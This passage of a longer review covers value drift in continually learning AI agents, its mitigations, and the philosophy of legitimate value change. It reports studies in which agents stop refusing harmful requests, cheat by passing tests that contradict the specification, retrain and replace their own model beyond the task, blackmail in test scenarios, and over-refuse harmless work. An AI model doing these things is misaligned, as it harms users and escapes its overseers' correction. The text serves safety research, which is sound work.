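In one set-up, a language model invents coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Researchers ran this process on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. The models' safety declined gradually throughout, even though the training data they generated contained nothing openly harmful. In another, an agent learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. After training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

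Shao and colleagues compare this loss to catastrophic forgetting. On that reading, the agents lost their caution but did not come to prefer harmful outcomes. The tests measured only behavior, so they cannot confirm this, but nothing in the training rewarded harm for its own sake.

A change outside the model can have a similar effect. The team let a program rearrange the steps of a coding system to improve its scores, without changing the language model itself. The best arrangement produced three answers and picked one, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and when the request was for a malicious program, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful.

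### Fewer refusals after building a memory

For their main memory test, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights. The agent worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and distilled its experience into written strategies. The team then put these strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies in context, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in the other 25% of cases, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

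They also tested whether agents would repeat whatever had earned good feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one customer service case, refunds had earned high ratings, and the agent offered a refund the customer had not asked for. In a medical case, reassurance had earned high ratings, and the agent recommended deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of them did so in any of the cases.

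The researchers wrote these histories by hand to bring out the problem, so 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. They also let an agent build its own history over 100 simulated customer conversations. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its conduct had collapsed. This was a single run with ten test questions at each stage, but it shows that drift through memory can be sudden, unlike the gradual drift seen in self-training.

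Later studies have found the same problem in newer models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. Attack success rose for every model on all three sets of tests. To check whether longer prompts were to blame, the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, on tasks in a web browser:

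| Model | Before | With notes | With extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The change in behavior therefore came from the content of the notes. The team then read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to carry out a task, which seemed to push the agent towards acting when it should have declined. In some cases, the notes had only helped the agent format its output correctly, so it completed a harmful task that it would previously have failed. These made up 39% of the cases for Claude on household tasks.

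Adding notes about past refusals kept attack success down but made the agents worse at harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. This suggests that memory had shifted their general balance between acting and declining, since a changed view of harm would more likely have made them selectively permissive. Zhao and colleagues saw no recovery in safety as the agents kept learning, and it was still falling in runs of more than 800 steps.

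For memory to cause harm, an agent must save something unsafe, retrieve it and act on it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tracked these steps in 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, after exposing the agents to some malicious tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. When an agent succeeded at a task, it could save an unsafe step along with a useful procedure. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) identifies this as a possible source of drift from within the agent. An agent that keeps whatever proved useful can also keep habits that were safe only in the setting where it learned them.

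*MemEvoBench* (2026) confirmed how much depends on the stored text. When its researchers removed memories that had already gone wrong, attack success dropped substantially.

### Requests that turn into standing goals

The most recent experiments come closer to measuring a change in what an agent pursues. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including several versions of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In each test, a user first asked for a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user said it didn't need to keep asking. The agent then wrote a note about the session, which the researchers put into a new session where the stakes were much higher, such as one involving a large payment to an unverified account.

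Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of the high-stakes tests. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81%, depending on the type of test, and Opus in 35% to 58%. The agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without disturbing anyone, although the user had only asked them to stop seeking confirmation.

Liang and colleagues distinguish between broadening a request while saving it and broadening it while using it. Suppose a tenant tells the delivery robot not to ring the bell today because a baby is asleep. The robot might save this as "this tenant doesn't want the bell", or it might record the whole conversation accurately and still stop ringing for good. The experiments found both kinds of broadening. Judges rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. Full transcripts, which leave nothing out, also raised unsafe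 actions to between 10% and 60% in the same two models.

In a variation, the user said only that the agent should prioritise speed "here". Depending on the model, the agent recorded speed as a lasting goal in 77% to 99% of the resulting notes, and it tied speed to the current task in 32 of 575. This is the closest these studies come to showing an acquired value, because the agent turned a passing instruction into a goal it pursued in later, unrelated work, at the expense of safety checks.

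Notes also changed the standards agents used to judge a user's work. After a user asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. After a user complained about feedback that let errors through, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The same model can evidently become too lenient or too harsh depending on its notes.

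In the last set of tests, agents spent ten sessions legitimately updating out-of-date software tests. They then faced tests that contradicted the written specification, so that passing them meant cheating. These are the percentages of runs in which each model cheated:

| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 28–30 | 4, 16 and 19 points higher, respectively |
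| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 | 19 |

Within the Sonnet and Opus families, the newer model was affected more. Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, barely changed here but drifted in another way. Notes from users who wanted tougher feedback led it to report flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to expose failures and loaded the notes automatically, whereas a working agent might never retrieve them. The rates are therefore likely to be higher than in everyday use. The team also found that a note's breadth did not reliably predict how unsafely an agent would act on it, so someone who only read the notes could miss the problem.

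### Small drifts in a distorted society

Most of these experiments pair one agent with one user. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) studied about 1,200 agents that simulated people and talked to one another. Each had a background and values taken from a real participant in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The values lay on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (a concern with security) to self-expression. Pairs of agents discussed subjects such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age, and each agent saved a summary of the discussion and how it had affected the agent's values. Agents took part in six conversations on average.

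A language model judged the values that each agent expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history. On the strict measure, which counts a move to a balanced position as a change, few agents drifted. The population's values nevertheless ended up far from the ones the researchers had assigned:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that drifted | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
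| Agents that showed their assigned values at the outset | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Moderate on both scales at the end (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Most of the gap between assigned and expressed values existed before any drift could occur, because more than half of the agents never expressed their assigned values. Agents instructed to be persuasive were especially likely to depart from theirs. Anyone who had compared the final values only with the assigned ones would have reported massive drift, even though most of the agents had expressed different values from the start. A study of drift therefore has to measure an agent's initial values rather than infer them from its instructions.

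The low drift rates are also weaker evidence of stability than they appear. An agent that starts out expressing the underlying model's usual views may have little room to move. When Atif and colleagues removed the personal backgrounds and kept only the assigned values, GPT-4o agents showed those values 71% of the time, and their drift rate rose to 3.7%, which is only three of the 82 agents tested. The judge was also an AI model, and Atif and colleagues treat all their percentages as approximate.

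### Learning that developers do not choose

In these societies, each agent had its own memory, so it could influence others only by talking to them. If agents share a memory, one agent's note can directly affect the rest. In a group of a hundred agents, a conclusion that comes up about once in 1,000 tasks could then reach every agent after each had done about ten tasks.

Some values may spread more easily than others. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that a wish for long-term influence is especially likely to spread because, unlike a liking for tidy code, it gives an agent a reason to pass the same wish on to later copies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an indirect form of this that already exists, in which some chatbot personas have encouraged users to post text online that helps other people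 bring up the same persona. Coding agents that share an instruction file already have a more direct channel, though none of the experiments described here has measured values spreading through one. The notes in *The Memory Trap* suggest that values could spread this way even if no agent sought influence, since one user's request for speed could become a goal for every agent that read it.

What an agent learns after release depends on the work people give it, whether or not that learning is shared. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the agent learns whatever behaviour its job rewards. The same essay compares this to how people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and how negotiators may become more manipulative. One existing learning agent practised doing homework for a simulated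 student without leaving obvious signs of AI use, so improving at the job included getting better at hiding the use of AI. How far such an agent could drift depends partly on whether its updates are limited and whether people can read them.

Developers may not choose when training takes place. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which agents retrained and replaced the model they ran on when asked only to fix a software fault.

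All this makes tests before release less informative. The agent whose conduct collapsed by round 60, for example, would have passed a test at round 50. Evaluators can put a new model through thousands of invented situations, but they can't easily reproduce months of memories in which each event led to the next. They could retest the agent at intervals after release, but this would be expensive. In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan notes that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that stays the same.

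## Keeping values stable and telling correction from drift

Much of the drift in these experiments came from ordinary work and harmless training data, so developers can't prevent it just by keeping bad examples away from an agent. They can hold something fixed while the agent learns, such as the evaluator that scores it or a copy of the original model. Every such method also slows some changes that people would want, because it doesn't distinguish corrections from drift.

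### A frozen evaluator

The simplest approach is to freeze the evaluator that judges the agent and let only the rest learn. For a language-model agent, the evaluator might be a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer) or a second language model with written instructions. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learns from its own daily work while a judge decides what enters its training data. Users seldom say outright whether an answer was good, so the system has to interpret their reactions before the model can learn from them.

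Freezing an evaluator prevents it from drifting but also preserves its errors. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, encountered this problem while preparing training data for Claude. They wanted examples of an assistant behaving well when it could reach a goal by unethical means. Selecting examples with their existing reward model worked even less well than using a language model that only checked whether the assistant had behaved well. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations. An accurate evaluator can also become inaccurate when the agent's behaviour changes, as happened with the light-seeking robot from Sussex.

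### Staying close to a reference model

Developers can also compare the agent with a frozen copy of an earlier version, called the reference model. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's responses become less like the reference model's:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is a situation, y is the agent's response and r is the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the agent gives that response, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. E averages over the situations in training and the agent's responses to them. The second line defines the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, which restrains individual weights, the KL penalty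 restrains only the agent's responses.

The policy that maximises J multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the delivery robot leaves a parcel outside a closed door 10% of the time and otherwise waits for a signature. Leaving it saves time and earns a reward of 1, while waiting earns 0. With β = 1, the best policy leaves the parcel 23% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so 94% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues saw this effect in practice when a weaker penalty let their models' opinions drift further.

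The choice of reference model matters as much as β. If the robot trains every night with β = 1, its makers could compare it with the original model or with the previous night's version. This is how often it would leave the parcel:

| Reference model | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Night 4 | Night 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| The previous night's version | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |

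With the moving reference, the robot ends the week as if β had been 0.2 from the start, although its makers never weakened the penalty.

The penalty also covers only situations that come up in training. If no fire alarm goes off, the penalty won't discourage a change in how the robot responds to alarms. It also discourages good changes as much as bad ones. If the original robot had wrongly left 90% of its parcels outside, the penalty would have slowed the correction.

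### Replaying alignment data

Replay preserved old skills in image networks, and it can do the same for alignment training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, trained a language model with 7 billion weights on six sets of preferences in turn. These covered following instructions, giving answers people prefer, avoiding harm, being helpful, staying safe and answering truthfully. To measure forgetting, they used backward transfer, which is the average change in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence:

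| Method | Backward transfer | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| Replay | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| Learned prompts that isolate tasks | +1.85 | 18.81 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| Training on all six tasks at once | – | 38.00 |

Replay prevented about two thirds of the forgetting. The learned prompts prevented all of it, but the model learned so little that it ended with the lowest score in the table.

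LifeAlign adds several steps to replay:

1. Mix stored examples from earlier tasks with the new ones. After each task, add a random 20% of its data to the store and drop the oldest examples if the store is full.
2. Train on pairs of answers, giving less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. If p is the model's confidence in the better answer, relative to a reference model, the weight is (1 − p)². A pair at p = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and one at p = 0.9 gets 0.01.
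3. Take the resulting change in the weights and keep only its strongest components, enough to account for 90% of its total strength.
4. Split what remains into a part that points along the directions of earlier updates and a part at right angles to them. Halve the first part and keep all of the second.
5. Add the result to the model.

If a model had two weights and its earlier updates had all changed only the first, step 4 would reduce a new update of (4, 3) to (2, 3). Steps 3 and 4 accounted for most of the improvement in backward transfer. As scored by an AI judge, backward transfer was −7.02 without steps 2 to 4, −4.47 with step 2 alone, −0.01 with steps 3 and 4 alone, and +1.31 with all three.

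The averages in the table need careful reading because two of the three measures behind them count words shared with a reference answer, so a response that expresses the same value in different words could score badly. On the judge's ratings alone, elastic weight consolidation led to more forgetting than plain training did (−11.82 against −9.21). LifeAlign's result on that measure fell to −1.74 when Li and colleagues switched to a model from Mistral.

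The scores also count any loss of an earlier preference as a failure, so they can't show whether a model could give up a preference that people later judged to be a mistake. Step 4 could even make such a correction harder, since it halves the overlap with earlier updates whether the new lesson reinforces or reverses them.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) avoided catastrophic forgetting while training a model on 1,500 user interactions, with a new preference after every 500. Those preferences were complementary, so the model never had to choose between them. In a related test, a model adapted to a user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 interactions its answers beat the original model's over 85% of the time. An agent that learns this quickly may need replay often. Replay also requires developers to store old examples, and because of privacy concerns, Li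 and colleagues want a version that works without stored data.

### Repeating character training

Developers could also keep training an agent's general character after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving an agent a small amount of character training each day before it returns to work. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* expresses hope for advances that would make an assistant's character hard to override, even when someone fine-tunes the weights directly.

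Some learning agents already have a pause when character training could take place. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He et al., 2026) describes a method that turns a day's interactions into lasting changes to an agent's policy before its user comes back. On a four-day benchmark, the gains lasted from one night to the next and carried over to unfamiliar work. But the method trains an agent to serve its user better, and the benchmark was about user preferences, so the results don't show what nightly character training would do.

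Character training will help only if it carries over to situations it didn't cover. The best evidence that it can comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tested Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, measured in tokens (pieces of words):

| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
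|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with fuller ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with fuller reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, yet training on this data changed what Claude did when it had to act. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results but did not fix misbehavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

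The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a lot. Claude produced the advice data by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from training on such documents also survived later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for an agent that keeps learning. However, that later training was meant to make the model harmless, whereas an agent's job might reward harmful behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in an environment that encourages it.

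Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of research priorities rather than an experiment, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that carefully designed training can generalise well on particular tests, mostly with smaller or older models, while Lindsey describes how such training often turns out. The failed attempt to train on similar dilemmas is an example of the poor generalisation Lindsey describes.

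Other results are also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of adding documents about aligned or misaligned AIs between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. The documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. On realistic tests, the kind of document the model had read made little difference. But Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they have first read different descriptions of how they should behave. The order of training could therefore matter for nightly updates too, though nobody has shown how long such an effect lasts in deployment.

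A model's character can also drift within a session, even though its weights don't change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models moved furthest from their usual assistant persona in conversations about emotional problems and AI self-awareness, and stayed close to it in coding and writing. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in long coding sessions in some models. Adding an "anchor" moved all 23 models back towards the assistant persona, but compressing the session's history did not reliably do so. The models were continuing sessions they had not produced, so they might drift differently in their own work. Both studies measured manner and self-description more than values.

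When drift takes a known form, developers may be able to repair it quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models. But each agent needed a benchmark for the problem it was fixing, and a new kind of drift would not have one.

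### Small, readable and reversible updates

Another way to limit drift is to restrict what the agent can change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends updates that are bounded, so the agent can't move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and legible, so people can read what it has learned. Text notes can meet both conditions. A filter can check what the agent saved, and developers can delete a bad note or restore an earlier file.

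A memory system can also be designed to revise what it has stored slowly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, separate what a user has just said from the user's lasting profile, and change the profile only when the evidence is strong enough. The delivery robot would treat one request not to ring the bell as evidence about today, but several over a month might change the tenant's profile. The method improved robustness to ambiguous and conflicting evidence. It helps keep the user's profile accurate, but an agent with an accurate profile can still please the user at other people's expense.

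*The Memory Trap* showed that people can read a note and still miss the danger in it. Notes are also easy to copy, so a harmful persona made of text could spread without anyone stealing a model's weights. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

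Bounded text notes might also be inadequate for the hardest work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI could not invent whole new fields of knowledge if it could store what it learned only in its context. If he is right, developers who want such discoveries will have a reason to allow weight changes that nobody can easily read or limit.

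### Why earlier tests lose force

A test before release measures one version of an agent, so its results may not apply once the agent has learned more. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk from 2025 and early 2026, Stephanie Chan extends this point to training on feedback, which developers normally do once, before they freeze the model.

A small change in an agent's behavior can greatly weaken an earlier test result. If an agent fails none of 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios, evaluators can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 0.1% of such scenarios. Suppose the agent then learns something, and its KL divergence from the tested version, averaged over the same scenarios, is 0.02. By Pinsker's inequality, its failure rate may have risen by up to √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. To limit the possible rise to one point, developers would have to keep the divergence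 down to 0.0002.

This is a worst case, and most updates would do far less harm. But even a very small bound applies only to the scenarios in the test, not to situations that arise because the agent now has months of memories or has taken on new kinds of work.

The agent might also become harder to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin, who also proposed the two-gate rule, call an agent teachable if it can still absorb corrections after any changes it is allowed to make to itself (*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, 2026). An agent could lose this ability without wanting to resist correction, for example by gradually giving human feedback less weight than task success. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the loss, because the agent would still behave well in familiar situations.

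The researchers illustrate the idea with a small classifier. They stopped training one copy at a fixed limit and trained another well past it, which left accuracy nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both copies the same corrections and measured the improvement on new examples. The copy that had trained longer improved 11.8% less, but both gains were tiny (0.0050 and 0.0044) and varied between runs by much more than the difference between them. The result shows what a loss of teachability could look like, but it's weak evidence that further training causes one.

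Wang and colleagues propose regularly giving an agent a fixed set of corrections and checking whether its behaviour also changes in new cases. They would also reserve some capacity for corrections so that ordinary training cannot use it up. In a 2026 conference talk, Chan tests whether learning from context can reduce forgetting. A model that can work out from its context which task it is doing may be able to limit its weight updates to what that task requires.

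### Who may change an agent's values

Developers could try to make an agent's values permanent. This would be suitable if they had got everything right, but it would also preserve any errors, and an agent that protects its goals may resist correction.

A second policy is to let values change only with human approval. People can then correct errors they discover after release, and an agent that thinks its values are wrong can say so without acting on its own conclusion. The quality of the values depends on who approves them and what those people know. An agent that can influence these people may be able to steer their decision, much as the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example did by choosing which parent to ask.

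Anthropic hopes for agreement from Claude as well as control over it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors and aims at reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles and particular judgements support one another after careful thought. If Claude disagrees after real reflection, Anthropic says "we want to know about it" (quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*). Claude can argue for a change, but Anthropic writes the constitution and calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

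The hope is that values an agent has thought through will hold up better in new situations. Wang and colleagues object that a constitution works only while the agent keeps treating it as binding. An agent that can change how it learns might still follow the text in familiar cases but stop applying the constitution's principles to new ones.

Endorsement is also hard to interpret when training produces it. Kutasov and colleagues taught models about the constitution partly to get them to adopt its values. If such a model later endorses those values, it may have judged them well or just learned to agree. The models also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, so even the agreement was incomplete.

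### Approval by the earlier values

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with people, whose values also change through their own choices. One criterion is that a change is legitimate if the person would have approved of it based on the values they held beforehand. This rules out most accidental drift. For example, the delivery robot's original values gave it no reason to want to become especially fond of the third-floor kitchen.

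The criterion fails when the earlier values are the problem. Suppose the robot has come to care more about avoiding complaints than about delivering parcels, and its makers want to reverse this. Judging by its present values, the robot would reject the repair because it would lead to more complaints, even though it would restore what the makers had wanted all along.

Earlier values can also fail when an agent can't use them to assess what lies ahead. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses someone who could become a vampire but can't know what that life is like without living it. Becoming a vampire would also change what the person cares about. Paul argues that people deciding whether to have a child face much the same difficulty. They can't compare the two lives in advance by how each would feel, but they can choose the new life to discover what it is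 like and what they would come to care about.

### Approval by the later values

If the earlier self can't judge, perhaps the later one should. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards values they don't yet fully grasp, such as a student who takes a music class hoping to come to love classical music. The tastes the student is trying to acquire can explain why the effort is worthwhile in a way that their present tastes can't fully do. In cases like this, the later values have some claim to authority.

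But a bad change can make the agent approve of it afterward. In Paul's thought experiment, everyone who has become a vampire recommends it. Similarly, an agent that gave itself a utility function of 1 for every situation would fully approve of the switch. Even brainwashing would meet the criterion, as long as it worked completely.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to past, present and future selves. A person rates each option by a weighted average of the values they have at different times:

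U(option) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(option)

Here uᵢ is self i's rating of the option and wᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and can differ between selves.

The average avoids giving any single self complete control, but it can still go wrong, as the agent with the constant utility function shows. If the delivery robot keeps its values, its present and future selves both rate the future at 10. If it switches, its present self rates the future at 0 and its future self rates it at 100. With equal weights, switching scores 50 and keeping its values scores 10. The robot would switch whenever the future self had a weight above 0.1.

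Averaging makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for both selves, a problem Pettigrew discusses at length. The robot's new function uses the largest number available, but that doesn't show that its life is going ten times better. We can at least compare how strongly people seem to feel about things at different ages, whereas an artificial agent may be able to set its ratings as high as it likes.

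### The quality of the process

A third criterion is how the change came about. Callard's music student works gradually towards the new value, learns from people who already appreciate music and can see along the way whether the effort is working. A similar standard for an agent might require accurate information, reasons that people can check, and a chance to stop or reverse the change. An agent that turns one user's request for speed into a permanent goal would fail this standard, because nothing in the process checked whether the user meant the request to last.

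People can apply this criterion before they know whether the new values are better, but a careful process can still produce terrible values. For example, an agent that cares about the welfare of conscious beings might stop caring about animals if the best available theory held that only creatures with language are conscious. The agent could study the theory and discuss every step openly with its developers, and they could agree with its reasoning. If the theory were wrong, the agent would then be disregarding the welfare of conscious animals.

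A bad process can also have a good result. A disk fault might delete exactly the records that had made the delivery robot care too much about complaints. Nobody would have reviewed or justified the change, but the makers would have no reason to restore the records. The makers and the robot might also disagree about what a good process is. A robot that stores only complaints could consider its method sound because it has evidence for everything it believes.

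Developers can save an artificial agent, let a copy change for a limited time, and then show the saved version what happened, which is impossible with people. The saved version would still judge by its old values, but it would know much more about the results than Paul's would-be vampire could. It might reject a worthwhile change if it lacked the concepts to understand it, as someone with no interest in music might after hearing a student describe a year of lessons. Developers would then have to decide which version to keep, using their own values.

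## How adaptiveness is measured when the yardstick can change

Developers need a standard to decide which version of an agent to keep. Adaptiveness is how well an agent's changes meet a stated standard in the conditions it encounters, so the same change can be adaptive by one standard and harmful by another. Biologists and people who simulate evolution usually ask whether a change helps an agent survive or reproduce. Decision theorists ask whether it serves the agent's own values, and engineers ask whether it improves performance on an objective they have chosen.

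Suppose the delivery robot learns to spend its days parked beside its charger. It never collides with anything and may last for years, so it does well on survival, but its makers would call it a failure. Whether it does well by its own values depends on whether it still cares about delivering parcels.

### Staying within limits

In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat, which could adapt without anyone telling it how. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables within physiological limits. These are quantities that survival depends on, such as body temperature or blood sugar. If blood sugar falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into sugar. If blood sugar rises too high, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver takes sugar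 out of the blood.

Learned behaviour can meet the same standard. A kitten that has never seen a fire may walk almost into it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, which keeps its skin temperature within limits.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current that grows as its magnet swings away from the centre, which pushes their magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settle at the centre or swing further and further out. The magnets' positions represent essential variables. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a switch in its unit moves to the next of 25 settings, which change the connections. Ashby took the values for these settings from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps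 moving until the magnet comes back. The four switches allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

In one test, Ashby reversed a connection in a stable unit of the homeostat, so that any swing of the magnet grew. The first new setting brought the magnet back. After a second reversal, three settings failed and the fourth worked. Ashby also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when building the machine. The magnets became unstable, the switches moved, and the machine settled into a new arrangement. It became unstable again when Ashby removed the fibre, because the new settings depended on it. Adapting to the fibre had left the homeostat less suited to its old conditions.

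Ashby chose the 45° limit. With a limit of 80°, the same machine would have tolerated larger swings, searched less often, and still counted as adapted. An agent that could widen its own limits could pass this test without behaving any better.

Ashby also considers whether the standard is too narrow, since by this measure the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes might seem better adapted than Archimedes. He admits that the question is not easy and applies the standard mainly to simpler creatures, but maintains that it fits at least some human activities.

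In the lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) raises a difficulty with the word "essential". If an organism can survive a variable going out of bounds and then adapt, it is unclear in what sense the variable was essential. Di Paolo blames the tendency to equate adaptation with staying alive. One could reply that the variable reaches the limit that triggers a change before it reaches the one that kills, as a person feels hungry long before starving. But then someone, or evolution, has to set the first limit.

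A 2000 experiment by Di Paolo shows how this standard can agree with a designer's. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce robots with homeostatic plasticity, like Barandiaran's agents, that steered towards lights while keeping their neurons within their normal ranges. He then swapped a robot's left and right sensors, which had never happened during its evolution. The robot turned the wrong way, its neurons left their normal range, and its connections changed until it approached lights again. Nothing in the robot measured its success at finding lights. It recovered because evolution had linked stable neural activity to light-seeking, and a robot without that link might have become stable while doing something useless.

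### Counting survivors

Ashby distinguishes two processes that people call adaptation. A species may evolve the ability to shiver, and an animal with that ability may start shivering when it gets cold. Similarly, a cat first learns to back away from fires and later uses that habit. Someone who watched the cat only once could not tell whether it had just learned the habit. To measure adaptation through learning, researchers need to compare the same agent before and after learning, or agents that can learn with agents that can't.

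Researchers can make the second kind of comparison with whole populations. In *Effects of Evolutionary and Lifetime Learning on Minds and Bodies*, Buresch, Eiben and colleagues (2005) studied evolution and lifetime learning in an artificial society, where an agent's mind and body can each affect how well it lives. The result of any such comparison depends on what researchers measure. For example, one society might support 200 agents that find food on 40% of their attempts, while another supports 80 agents that succeed on 70%. The first does better on population size and the second on individual success. Agents in the first society may find food less often because there are more of them.

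The same problem affects the study by Griffioen and colleagues in which learning saved a population from extinction. They also found that learning let poorly adapted agents survive, which they call a hiding effect. Judged by the number of survivors, learning saved the population, but testing what the agents could do at birth might show that they had improved little. Ackley and Littman's survival figures, which also favoured learning, need the same caution.

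Survival is even harder to interpret for an agent that people maintain. The delivery robot lasts only as long as its makers repair it and renew its contract. If they keep the robots they like and scrap the rest, survival mostly measures whether the makers approve. Selecting robots this way could also reward a robot for hiding its mistakes.

### Scoring a series of tasks

Engineers who study continual learning usually train a network on several tasks in turn and, after each one, test it on all of them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed three measures for the results. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Let b(j) be the accuracy on task j before any training, when the network's weights are random, and let T be the number of tasks. Then:

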